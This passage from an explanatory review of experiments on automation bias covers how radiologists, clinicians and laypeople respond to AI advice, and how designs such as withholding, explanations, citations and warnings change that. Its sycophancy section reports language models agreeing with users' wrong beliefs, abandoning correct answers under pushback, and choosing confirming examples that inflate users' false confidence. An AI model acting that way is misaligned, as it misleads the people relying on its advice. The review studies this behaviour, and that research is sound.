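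A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the radiologists were usually right when they rejected the AI's flags instead of revising their readings. For each radiologist, the AI flagged about 145 findings, and the radiologist rejected about 51 of them. But each radiologist missed only about 15 of the 91 findings that were really present, so at least 36 of the rejected flags were false alarms.

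The radiologists rarely deferred in the opposite case, when they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged. Each reported about 94 such findings, and the AI had missed only about 16 real ones, so at least 78 of the 94 counted as wrong. The radiologists should usually have deferred here, yet the eight of them together withdrew only 18 of these findings. Perhaps the absence of a triangle was easier to ignore than a triangle. But the "right" answers were majority votes among earlier radiologists, and Fogliato and colleagues had deliberately chosen images on which those radiologists disagreed, so some of the 78 are defensible readings.

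People can favor their first answer even when keeping it saves no effort. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 employees in South Korea to divide a hypothetical pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on simulated returns. Participants then saw an AI's recommended portfolio next to their own and chose again. A random half saw an aggressive portfolio and the rest a cautious one.

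Nineteen percent of participants left their first portfolio unchanged. Of those who revised, 95% moved towards the recommendation but made only about half of the suggested adjustment. On average, the final portfolios reflected 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

The boxes for the second choice started at 0%, so participants had to retype their old numbers to keep them. Copying the AI's numbers would have taken just as much typing. Their first portfolio was therefore an anchor rather than a default in the strict sense, and saving effort probably had little to do with its influence. If the boxes had started with the old numbers, even more people might have kept them.

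Moving halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, because there was no correct portfolio and the AI had no information about each person's tolerance for risk. But some participants overrated their own choice. About 27% believed that their first portfolio offered a higher return at lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for between 3% and 6%, depending on how closely the products' returns are assumed to move together. These participants changed their portfolios as much as others did, but less of the change was towards the AI's advice. Confirmation bias would produce this pattern, but Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the final choice, so some participants may have been justifying what they had just done.

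The advice changed how much risk people took without detectably changing their expected return per unit of risk. Everyone chose a portfolio before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show how much more their choices would have changed if they had seen it first.

### Evidence without a verdict

A "hypothesis-driven" system lets the user explore the evidence for and against each possible answer, but recommends none. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) tested this design on 290 people in the UK. In each round, participants saw 16 words, some deliberately misleading, and judged whether a given theme was present. They did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

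One of the five groups worked without AI. A second received only a recommendation, a third received one with an explanation, and a fourth received one with tools for exploring alternatives. The fifth had the tools but no recommendation. The AI's output came from GPT-4 and was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups.

Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory to look at the kinds of errors people made. The theory treats each case as producing some amount of evidence, and assumes that a person says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a personal threshold. This separates the ability to tell real cases from false ones (sensitivity, d′) from the amount of evidence the person requires (the criterion, c). If H is the share of real cases that the person accepts and F is the share of false cases that the person accepts, then

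d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the person is reluctant to say "yes", and a negative c means they say it readily.

Suppose two forensic analysts each examine 100 real matches between a suspect and some evidence, and 100 false ones.

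| | Strict analyst | Lenient analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Real matches accepted | 50 | 84 |
| False matches accepted | 16 | 50 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 134 | 134 |

The analysts are equally accurate and equally good at telling matches apart, but the lenient one implicates about three times as many innocent people.

In the experiment, c was an estimated 1.16 without AI. A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, a recommendation with tools by 0.21, and a recommendation with an explanation by 0.34. The tools alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a "hidden bias" by making people accept weaker evidence, and that the hypothesis-driven design avoids this bias.

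The evidence for the first claim is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second is weaker. The effects of a recommendation alone and of the tools alone differ by only 0.10, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so chance could explain the difference.

"Bias" may also be the wrong word. People without AI were very reluctant to say "yes", and even the largest drop in the threshold for saying "yes" left it on the strict side, at 0.82. If missing a theme is as bad as imagining one, and about half the themes were real, a lower threshold would have been an improvement. A forensic analyst should be stricter because a false match can send an innocent person to prison.

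A better reason for concern is that the recommendations didn't detectably improve sensitivity, the ability to distinguish real themes from false ones. Because the AI was right 70% of the time, its recommendations were evidence. Someone using them well would have needed less support from the words to answer "yes" after a "yes" recommendation and more after a "no", which might have improved their sensitivity. Instead, participants mainly became more willing to answer "yes".

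Participants took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision with the tools that gave no recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds with a simple recommendation. Without a recommendation, their sensitivity also improved the most between the practice and test rounds, so the extra effort may have helped them learn. Benk and Miller report that experts were as susceptible to the shift as novices, but their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about the task, so this is weak evidence about forensic analysts or doctors.

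### Trauma teams with and without recommendations

Emergency doctors have little time to explore evidence, but software can gather it for them. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested a display for teams treating badly injured children. One version only summarised the patient's injuries and vital signs, highlighting abnormal values. Another also estimated risks and recommended for or against a blood transfusion and brain surgery.

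Thirty-five doctors and other providers each completed 12 simulated cases: three with no AI, three with an AI summary, and six with the summary and recommendations. For each case, they listened to a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half and had 30 seconds afterward to finish their answers. The recommendations appeared at the end of the report, and a quarter of them were wrong.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
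|---|---|---|
| Summary against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the summary and recommendation together clearly beat having no AI. The difference between this combination and the summary alone was not statistically significant, so the result doesn't establish that adding a recommendation helps.

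The participants' behaviour gives further reason for doubt. In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, they moved on to the next case before it appeared. After seeing one, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 16 times, and at least twice they switched the other way. The net gain from switching was therefore at most 14 decisions, or about three percentage points. The overall improvement was larger, from about 55% of decisions correct without AI to between 64% and 68% with the combination. Some participants gave their first answer only after seeing the recommendation, which may account for more of the improvement. But decisions were not detectably more accurate when the recommendation was right than when it was wrong, which is hard to explain if the recommendations caused most of the improvement.

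Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, while twelve ignored them. One emergency doctor liked that a conflicting recommendation "forces me to stop and think", even when it is wrong. In earlier interviews about the design, some doctors had found a risk level hard to interpret without a recommendation. One said that if they were shown "medium risk", they would ask, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

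When participants saw the recommendation late, they started from their own first answers, as the veterinary radiologists did. Time pressure may strengthen the influence of whichever answer comes first. Mastrianni and colleagues cite one experiment in which people with less time stayed closer to an AI prediction shown at the start, and another in which they stayed closer to their own initial decision.

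An AI system can also show its answer with material for checking it. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 69 physicians, who read chest X-rays with an AI diagnosis and, for some images, four confirmed examples of the diagnosed condition. When the AI was right, physicians were correct 69% of the time with the examples and 64% with the diagnosis alone, a difference well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, they were correct 27% of the time with or without the examples. They did no better on those images without AI (24%), so the low scores seem to reflect difficult images more than misleading advice.

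AI advice can mislead even when it doesn't recommend a specific treatment. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compared a recommended treatment with lists of options to consider or to avoid. The lists of options to avoid had the least influence overall, but when one wrongly included a high-quality plan, the share of participants choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

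### Withholding advice that is likely to mislead

McLaughlin and Spiess made a theoretical case for withholding uncertain advice from judges. In a 2023 experiment on knee injuries, researchers estimated how withholding it would affect doctors. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnoses and once without, two weeks apart. With the AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 8,000 readings, the AI corrected 833 errors and, in 132 cases, misled clinicians who had been right. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that it had ever misled them.

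The misleading diagnoses were concentrated among scans where the AI was least certain, with output in the middle of its range. The researchers used a statistical model to find the range in which the AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. Sixteen of the 200 scans fell in that range, and for those the researchers replaced the clinicians' AI-assisted answers with the answers the same clinicians had given without AI.

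| | All AI diagnoses shown | 16 diagnoses withheld (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians misled | 132 | 77 |
| Clinicians corrected | 833 | 806 |
| Total errors | 290 | 265 |
| Accuracy | 96.4% | 96.7% |

Withholding some of the AI's answers cut the number of misled readings by 42% but raised overall accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because the AI rarely misled anyone and withholding also removed some useful corrections. Even this gain may be overestimated, since the researchers chose the range and tested it on the same scans. A later simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, found that withholding helps when the person is better than the AI, but that showing every answer is preferable when the AI is better.

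Both simulations had to assume how clinicians would behave when the AI gave no answer. The knee researchers assumed that clinicians would decide as they had without any AI, but their experiment included no cases in which the AI withheld its diagnosis. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had severe breathing problems, which could come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination. Each cause calls for its own treatment, so clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient.

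Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. A random half of the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the software withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, showing the message "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that they understood the message to be neutral. The results below cover only the decisions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

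| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed as many needed ones as when they saw wrong predictions. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, or the predictions the AI did show may have drawn their attention away from other conditions. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error for these patients.

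Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software at work and by two points among those who had. Experience may teach people what it means when the software makes no recommendation, but the experienced group also included more physicians, and the comparison was exploratory.

The decline from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and tiredness may explain some of it because the cases without AI always came first. The software also identified wrong predictions by looking up the correct diagnosis, which no hospital could do. A real system would have to rely on the AI's uncertainty, so it would miss some errors the AI made with high confidence.

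### Acceptance and correct decisions under each design

| Design | Effect on acceptance | Effect on correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer before the AI's (Fogliato and colleagues) | Radiologists reported 65% of flagged findings, against 71% when they saw the AI at once | 90% accurate, against 91% |
| Own portfolio before the AI's (Choi and colleagues) | 81% revised, typically moving about halfway | No correct answer; no detectable change in return per unit of risk |
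| Evidence and no verdict (Benk and Miller) | No recommendation to accept; evidence threshold close to that of people without AI | No detectable difference |
| Summary alone (Mastrianni and colleagues) | No recommendation to accept | No clear gain over no AI |
| Summary and recommendation (Mastrianni and colleagues) | Final answers matched 65% of the right recommendations that appeared in time and 48% of the wrong ones | Better than no AI, but not clearly better than the summary alone |
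| Withholding, simulated (knee scans) | 42% fewer misled readings | Accuracy up from 96.4% to 96.7% |
| Withholding, tested (Jabbour and colleagues) | Removed the wrong predictions that clinicians might have followed | 55% correct, against 50% with the predictions shown and 62% without AI |

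## Chatbot advice: fluent explanations and agreement with the user

A risk score does not depend on what the judge thinks of the defendant, but the answer from a chatbot built on a large language model (a system trained to generate text) can change with what the user types. The chatbot also usually gives an argument for its answer. Fluent arguments could make users more likely to accept any recommendation, right or wrong, much as a default does. Answers that follow the user's opinion could confirm that opinion whenever the user asks.

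### Doctors who change their answers

Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether doctors would revise a decision on a chatbot's advice. Fifty US doctors watched a video of an actor describing tiredness and breathlessness after a walk. Half, chosen at random, saw a white man, and the rest saw a Black woman. All the doctors answered four multiple-choice questions about the case. For two questions, they then read a response that GPT-4 had generated in advance, and for the other two they could question the chatbot themselves. After that, they could change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among doctors who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman.

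Many of the gains came from the question of where to send the patient. At first, only 12% of the doctors chose the recommended answer, which was a full dose of aspirin and a referral to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a stress test within two or three days.

These doctors were willing to change their first answers. But they all received the advice, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions a second time. The advice was also good, so the study doesn't show how doctors would respond to bad advice. When Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended the stress test instead, which would have supported the doctors' most common wrong answer.

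*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered advice. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

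Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the misled group got about 62% of the other three right, 29 percentage points less than the other group. The gap was probably larger among doctors who read the advice, since NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT. As in Dratsch's mammogram experiment, no group worked without AI, so part of the gap comes from the loss of correct advice. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The course evidently didn't make them immune to wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

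A simulation in Spain measured how often doctors would have made the AI's mistakes anyway. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only a random selection of them. They could name up to three diagnoses, which included the right one 74.6% of the time when they saw the suggestions and 62.3% when they didn't.

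When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see the suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they could not. About 70% of the matches that occurred when the suggestion was visible would therefore probably have happened without the assistant, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The test also favored the assistant, because doctors could not look anything up in either condition and at least one researcher was affiliated with the company that makes it.

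### Do written reasons help people catch errors?

A 2023 trial with 457 clinicians, described in Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*, was an early sign that explanations may not protect people from bad AI advice. The clinicians' diagnoses were right about 73% of the time without AI and 61.7% of the time with an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Heatmaps often showed that the biased AI was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have helped clinicians spot its mistakes, but they barely improved accuracy.

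Written reasons might be more persuasive than heatmaps because they take less effort to interpret. Sánchez finds it plausible that fluent language worsens automation bias, but notes that the studies in that review had not tested this directly. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) come close to testing it in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, with and without an AI that was right about ten of them. Each participant saw the AI's verdict and confidence in one of four formats. The table shows how much the AI raised or lowered their accuracy, in percentage points.

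| Format | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations increased both the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of wrong advice. Compared with the verdict alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people always responded this way, written explanations would improve overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, although a missed melanoma is more dangerous. Most of the participants' overall improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

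The explanations also had little to do with how the AI classified the photograph, because one model made the classification and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. When the first model mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole didn't match. Such features can be real and still mislead a person who doesn't know how often harmless moles have them.

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task. The photographs covered a much wider range of skin diseases, and the doctors named up to three possible diagnoses for each. AI raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 21.5 points, and wrong predictions hardly affected it. The researchers describe the doctors as resilient, but without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much.

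Medical students doing the same task were more likely than the doctors to be "deferential", defined as being right only when the AI was right. This is better evidence that expertise protects people, but the measure is flawed. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance of missing both of any two images the AI got wrong, and could then count as deferential. For the same reason, the finding that deferential people had been less accurate to begin with is partly a result of the definition.

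In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that doctors check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while laypeople use it to form one. If so, doctors should be good at catching wrong explanations that conflict with their own diagnosis but poor at catching those that repeat their own mistake. One advantage of written explanations was that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy much better than it had without AI.

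### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

How a chatbot explains its advice may matter as much as whether it does. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose the same 20 published cases, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The output gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification of each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

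The group shown step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group shown a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists being better able to judge the model's reasoning. But GPT-4's answers also changed with the format. It was right in 80% of cases when asked for step-by-step reasoning and 75% when asked for a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, its top diagnosis was right in 65% of cases. Step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases in which the output was equally right or wrong in every format. However, the format had the least chance to matter in those cases, so it is still unclear whether the gain came from radiologists judging the reasoning better or from GPT-4 giving more accurate answers.

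There is little evidence that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists notice wrong diagnoses. They followed 30% of wrong diagnoses presented with such reasoning. With a single diagnosis, they followed 25% when the accompanying text was correct and 31% when it wasn't. They agreed with a wrong top diagnosis much more often when it came in a list of five, between 63% and 80% of the time. A list can give the impression that it covers every possibility. However, GPT-4 was wrong about four cases in one format and seven in another, so these rates also depend on which cases it got wrong. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without GPT-4.

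Outside medicine, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) studied 228 people screening 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw written reasons for it. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's account of the experiment, decisions matched the AI's roughly 75% of the time among people who saw its recommendations and 54% among those who worked alone. Written reasons made evaluators especially willing to follow recommendations to reject. As a result, they turned down more proposals that a panel of four experts thought should advance, and made fewer of what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

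Accounts of this study conflict on whether explained recommendations helped. A conference abstract by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reports that people made better decisions with either kind of AI advice than without it, whereas Okoone reports that only the unexplained recommendations helped. Both report that adding reasons brought no further improvement. An override counted as "correct" if the four experts would have supported it, though Lane (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, notes that creative proposals, unlike diagnoses, have no correct answer. The result suggests that persuasive reasons could also discourage a doctor or a judge from overruling bad advice, but it comes from an innovation contest, where someone wrongly rejected loses an opportunity rather than their health or liberty.

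### Citations as a reason to trust

Some medical chatbots cite sources that users can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then read an AI assistant's answer and its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

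The researchers were most concerned about cases in which the assistant was wrong and the physician had been right. In these cases, physicians kept their correct answer 92% of the time if no source seemed to support the assistant, but only 34.8% of the time if at least one did. The drop is alarming, but it is based on only 48 decisions, and it looks different when compared with the cases in which the assistant was right.

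| | A source seemed to support the assistant | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Only the assistant was right | 121 cases; physician switched to the right answer in 93 | 50 cases; switched in 17 |
| Only the physician was right | 23 cases; physician gave up the right answer in 15 | 25 cases; gave it up in 2 |

When a source seemed supportive and only the physician or the assistant was right, the assistant was right in 121 of 144 cases, or 84%. Switching to its answer was usually the better choice, and it gained the physicians 93 right answers and lost them 15. They also had some reason to switch when no source seemed supportive, because the assistant was right in 50 of those 75 cases. The published counts imply that the assistant was right in 87.5% of all 736 decisions, so accepting every answer would have given the physicians a higher final score.

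Physicians who relied on apparently supportive sources were therefore using a helpful signal that sometimes failed. But the ratings don't prove that the sources caused the switching. A physician who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. Hiding the sources from a random half of the physicians would show whether the sources caused the switching.

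False confirmation also appears in these numbers. In 44 cases, the physician's first answer and the assistant's answer were both wrong, and none of those physicians ended up with the right answer. The two wrong answers may have differed in some cases, so the assistant did not necessarily confirm the physician's answer in all 44.

### Answers that follow the user's opinion

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to tell users what they want to hear, particularly by agreeing with beliefs they have stated or implied. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises several measurements from 2025. Wang and colleagues found that models from seven families agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average when the user simply stated it. Fanous and colleagues found that, on questions about medicine and mathematics, models changed a right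 answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreement highly.

Doctors sometimes ask chatbots to confirm what they already believe. One participant in Goh and colleagues' trial said they believed the drug nifedipine was unsuitable for the patient and asked whether that was correct. A sycophantic model could answer yes without assessing the drug, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the drug was unsuitable.

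A model can also repeat its user's view without flattering them. The assistant's only input in the Spanish simulation was the consultation, and a doctor who suspects one disease will ask mostly about the symptoms of that disease. This may be one reason the doctors so often made the same mistakes as the assistant even when they couldn't see its suggestions, although difficult cases would also produce shared mistakes.

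Hiding the doctor's opinion from the model could make its diagnosis less accurate. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026) found that models diagnosed skin conditions more accurately when they had the referring clinician's notes, but often relied too heavily on notes that were incomplete or misleading. A hospital that wants a second opinion may have to choose between a better-informed one and a more independent one. It could ask for both, first without the notes and then with them, and treat a change in the answer as a reason to review the case.

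People seem to like sycophantic answers. Batista and Griffiths describe experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants also rated the agreeable answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. If users prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, their satisfaction is a poor measure of the quality of its advice.

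### How a careful reasoner can be misled

Batista and Griffiths argue that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead people who have no confirmation bias. Their example is a variant of Wason's number puzzle in which the user guesses the rule behind 2, 4, 6 and the chatbot supplies further examples. The true rule is that all three numbers are even.

Suppose a user thinks the rule is equally likely to be "even numbers rising by two" or "any even numbers". The user also thinks that one in ten random sets of even numbers rises by two. If the chatbot picks sets at random, the user will probably soon see one like 12, 4, 30, which rules out the narrower rule. But if the user guesses the narrower rule and the chatbot picks a set to match, the user sees 8, 10, 12. A user who thinks this set was random will consider it ten times likelier under the narrower rule, and will raise their confidence in that rule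 from 50% to 91%. A second such set raises it to 99%. The user has reasoned correctly from a false belief about how the chatbot chose the sets. It would have shown matching sets whichever rule was true, so the correct likelihood ratio is 1 and the user's confidence should have stayed at 50%.

The paper also proves that such a chatbot brings its users no closer to the truth on average. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ the original numbers and d₁ the chatbot's example. A user updates by

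p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀).

If users state guesses in proportion to their beliefs and the chatbot draws d₁ from whatever they guess, their average belief after updating is exactly p(h | d₀), the same as before. In the example, half of the users guess the narrower rule and become 91% confident in it. Of those who guess the broader rule, one in ten sees a set rising by two and also becomes 91% confident in the narrower rule, while the rest drop to 0%. The average belief in the narrower rule is still 50%, but nearly everyone has become more certain of one rule or the other.

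The researchers tested the idea on 557 people using OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants saw three sets of numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6, and after each set they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
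| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default behaviour) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as much harm as the one instructed to confirm people's guesses. Another group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise the user but given no instructions about examples, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore matter more than a flattering tone, though the paper reports no direct test of that. Most people who saw random examples also failed to find the rule, but they rightly became much less confident.

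Participants could not test their own number sets, as Wason's students could, so the chatbot was their only source of evidence. The median participant finished in under six minutes, and nothing important was at stake. The sycophancy experiments with people therefore only suggest an effect on high-stakes decisions. The trials with doctors did involve medical decisions, although on invented or published cases, but none varied how readily the chatbot agreed with the doctor.

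### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should behave. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to what people intend its foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. Its other values include honesty and transparency, which bear on flattery and admitting uncertainty, and human agency, which bears on the user's autonomy. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to flatter, to express no more confidence than the evidence supports, and to encourage independent thinking instead of reliance.

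The two documents start from different principles but should often lead to the same answer. A doctor who asks whether a drug is unsuitable wants to find out, so a model that follows the doctor's intention would correct a mistaken belief, as would one that avoids flattery. The answers could differ when a user openly asks for reassurance or for the case in favour of a decision already made. Following the instruction would then respect the user's wishes but could strengthen a wrong belief.

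Neither document is evidence of how the models behave. OpenAI's guidance already included an instruction against sycophancy when the company released GPT-5.1, yet the examples that model chose by default left people more confident and rarely helped them find the rule. Each example was true, so a model could have this effect without ever complimenting the user. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, and its successors would need the same test.

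## Warnings, time and the effort of overriding

A court or hospital can change how easily people accept an AI's recommendation without removing it from the screen. The institution can warn people that the AI makes mistakes, slow them down, or change how much work it takes to reject the advice. These measures can lead people to accept wrong advice less often, but also to reject correct advice more often.

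Suppose the AI is right in a share *r* of cases. If a measure raises people's accuracy by *x* percentage points when the advice is wrong and lowers it by *y* points when the advice is right, their overall accuracy changes by

(1 − *r*) × *x* − *r* × *y*.

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a drop of one percentage point in users' accuracy when its advice is right cancels a gain of nine points when its advice is wrong.

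### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments based on earlier work at the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. Whether a sample counted as diseased depended only on which colour was in the majority. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60/40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

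In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others were told that 80% were correct, and the rest were given neither figure. In the second, 100 people read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased, while 98 read only that AI can help reduce human error. The third repeated this comparison and added a group that read the warning but worked without AI.

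| Experiment and group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar samples where the AI was right | Errors on the first kind of sample, AI switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: told neither | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 3% | 24% |
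| 3: no AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

For the groups with AI, the first column of figures is the share of wrong advice they followed, and the second is the share of right advice they rejected on the hardest samples. Nobody made many errors on the easier samples.

Telling students the error rate more than halved the wrong advice they followed, and they rejected little more of the right advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that developers should emphasise the error rate instead of the accuracy, but the difference between students told the error rate (13%) and those told the accuracy (20%) was not statistically significant. The error-rate group differed clearly only from students given neither figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples.

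The general warning had a large effect in the second experiment and almost none in the third, where the difference between 32% and 35% could easily be due to chance. Pooling the two experiments gives a drop from about 32% to 24%.

Even with the warning, people who used the AI made about twice as many mistakes as people who worked without it. Across all 60 samples in the third experiment, the unaided group averaged about 1.9 errors, compared with 3.8 for the warned group and 3.9 for the unwarned group. Deferring to this AI was a mistake because it was right only 83% of the time, while people working alone were right about 97% of the time. Many of the radiologists and doctors in other experiments had better reason to defer, because the AI was more accurate than they were.

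Participants followed the AI even though most knew it made errors. In the third experiment, 85% of the warned group and 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed errors, and both groups put the error rate at around 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the students who had received neither figure estimated the error rate most accurately but also followed the most wrong advice. Participants may have known roughly how often the AI failed but not on which samples. A warning that it struggled with one particular mix of colours might have helped more, but none of the three experiments included one.

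Vicente and Matute also argue that the warning stopped people from repeating the AI's error after the AI was switched off. In the third experiment, only the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the unaided group at that stage. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the second experiment is better evidence for this benefit.

### Does a warning make people check?

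A warning might work by making people look harder at the evidence. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Check the box!* with people choosing job applicants on an AI-based dashboard. They told some participants that the system could make errors, reminded others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. The participants warned about errors checked the applicants' information more thoroughly. The reminder of responsibility had no such effect.

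Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants. This is a correlation, and conscientious people may do both. Kupfer and colleagues measured automation bias by how thoroughly participants checked, which doesn't distinguish accepting wrong advice from rejecting right advice. Vicente and Matute list the experiment among those that have not clearly shown that such information protects people's decisions.

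The researchers also recommend showing the data in a less condensed form, because participants who saw highly condensed data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. But a summary takes less time to read, so the shorter time is weak evidence that these participants were careless.

### Doctors who saw how their patients did

People could learn from the results of their decisions what a warning doesn't teach them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (July 2026), Vinas, Blanco and Matute showed 105 doctors a series of 60 fictional patients with a rare disease. An AI had labelled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups.

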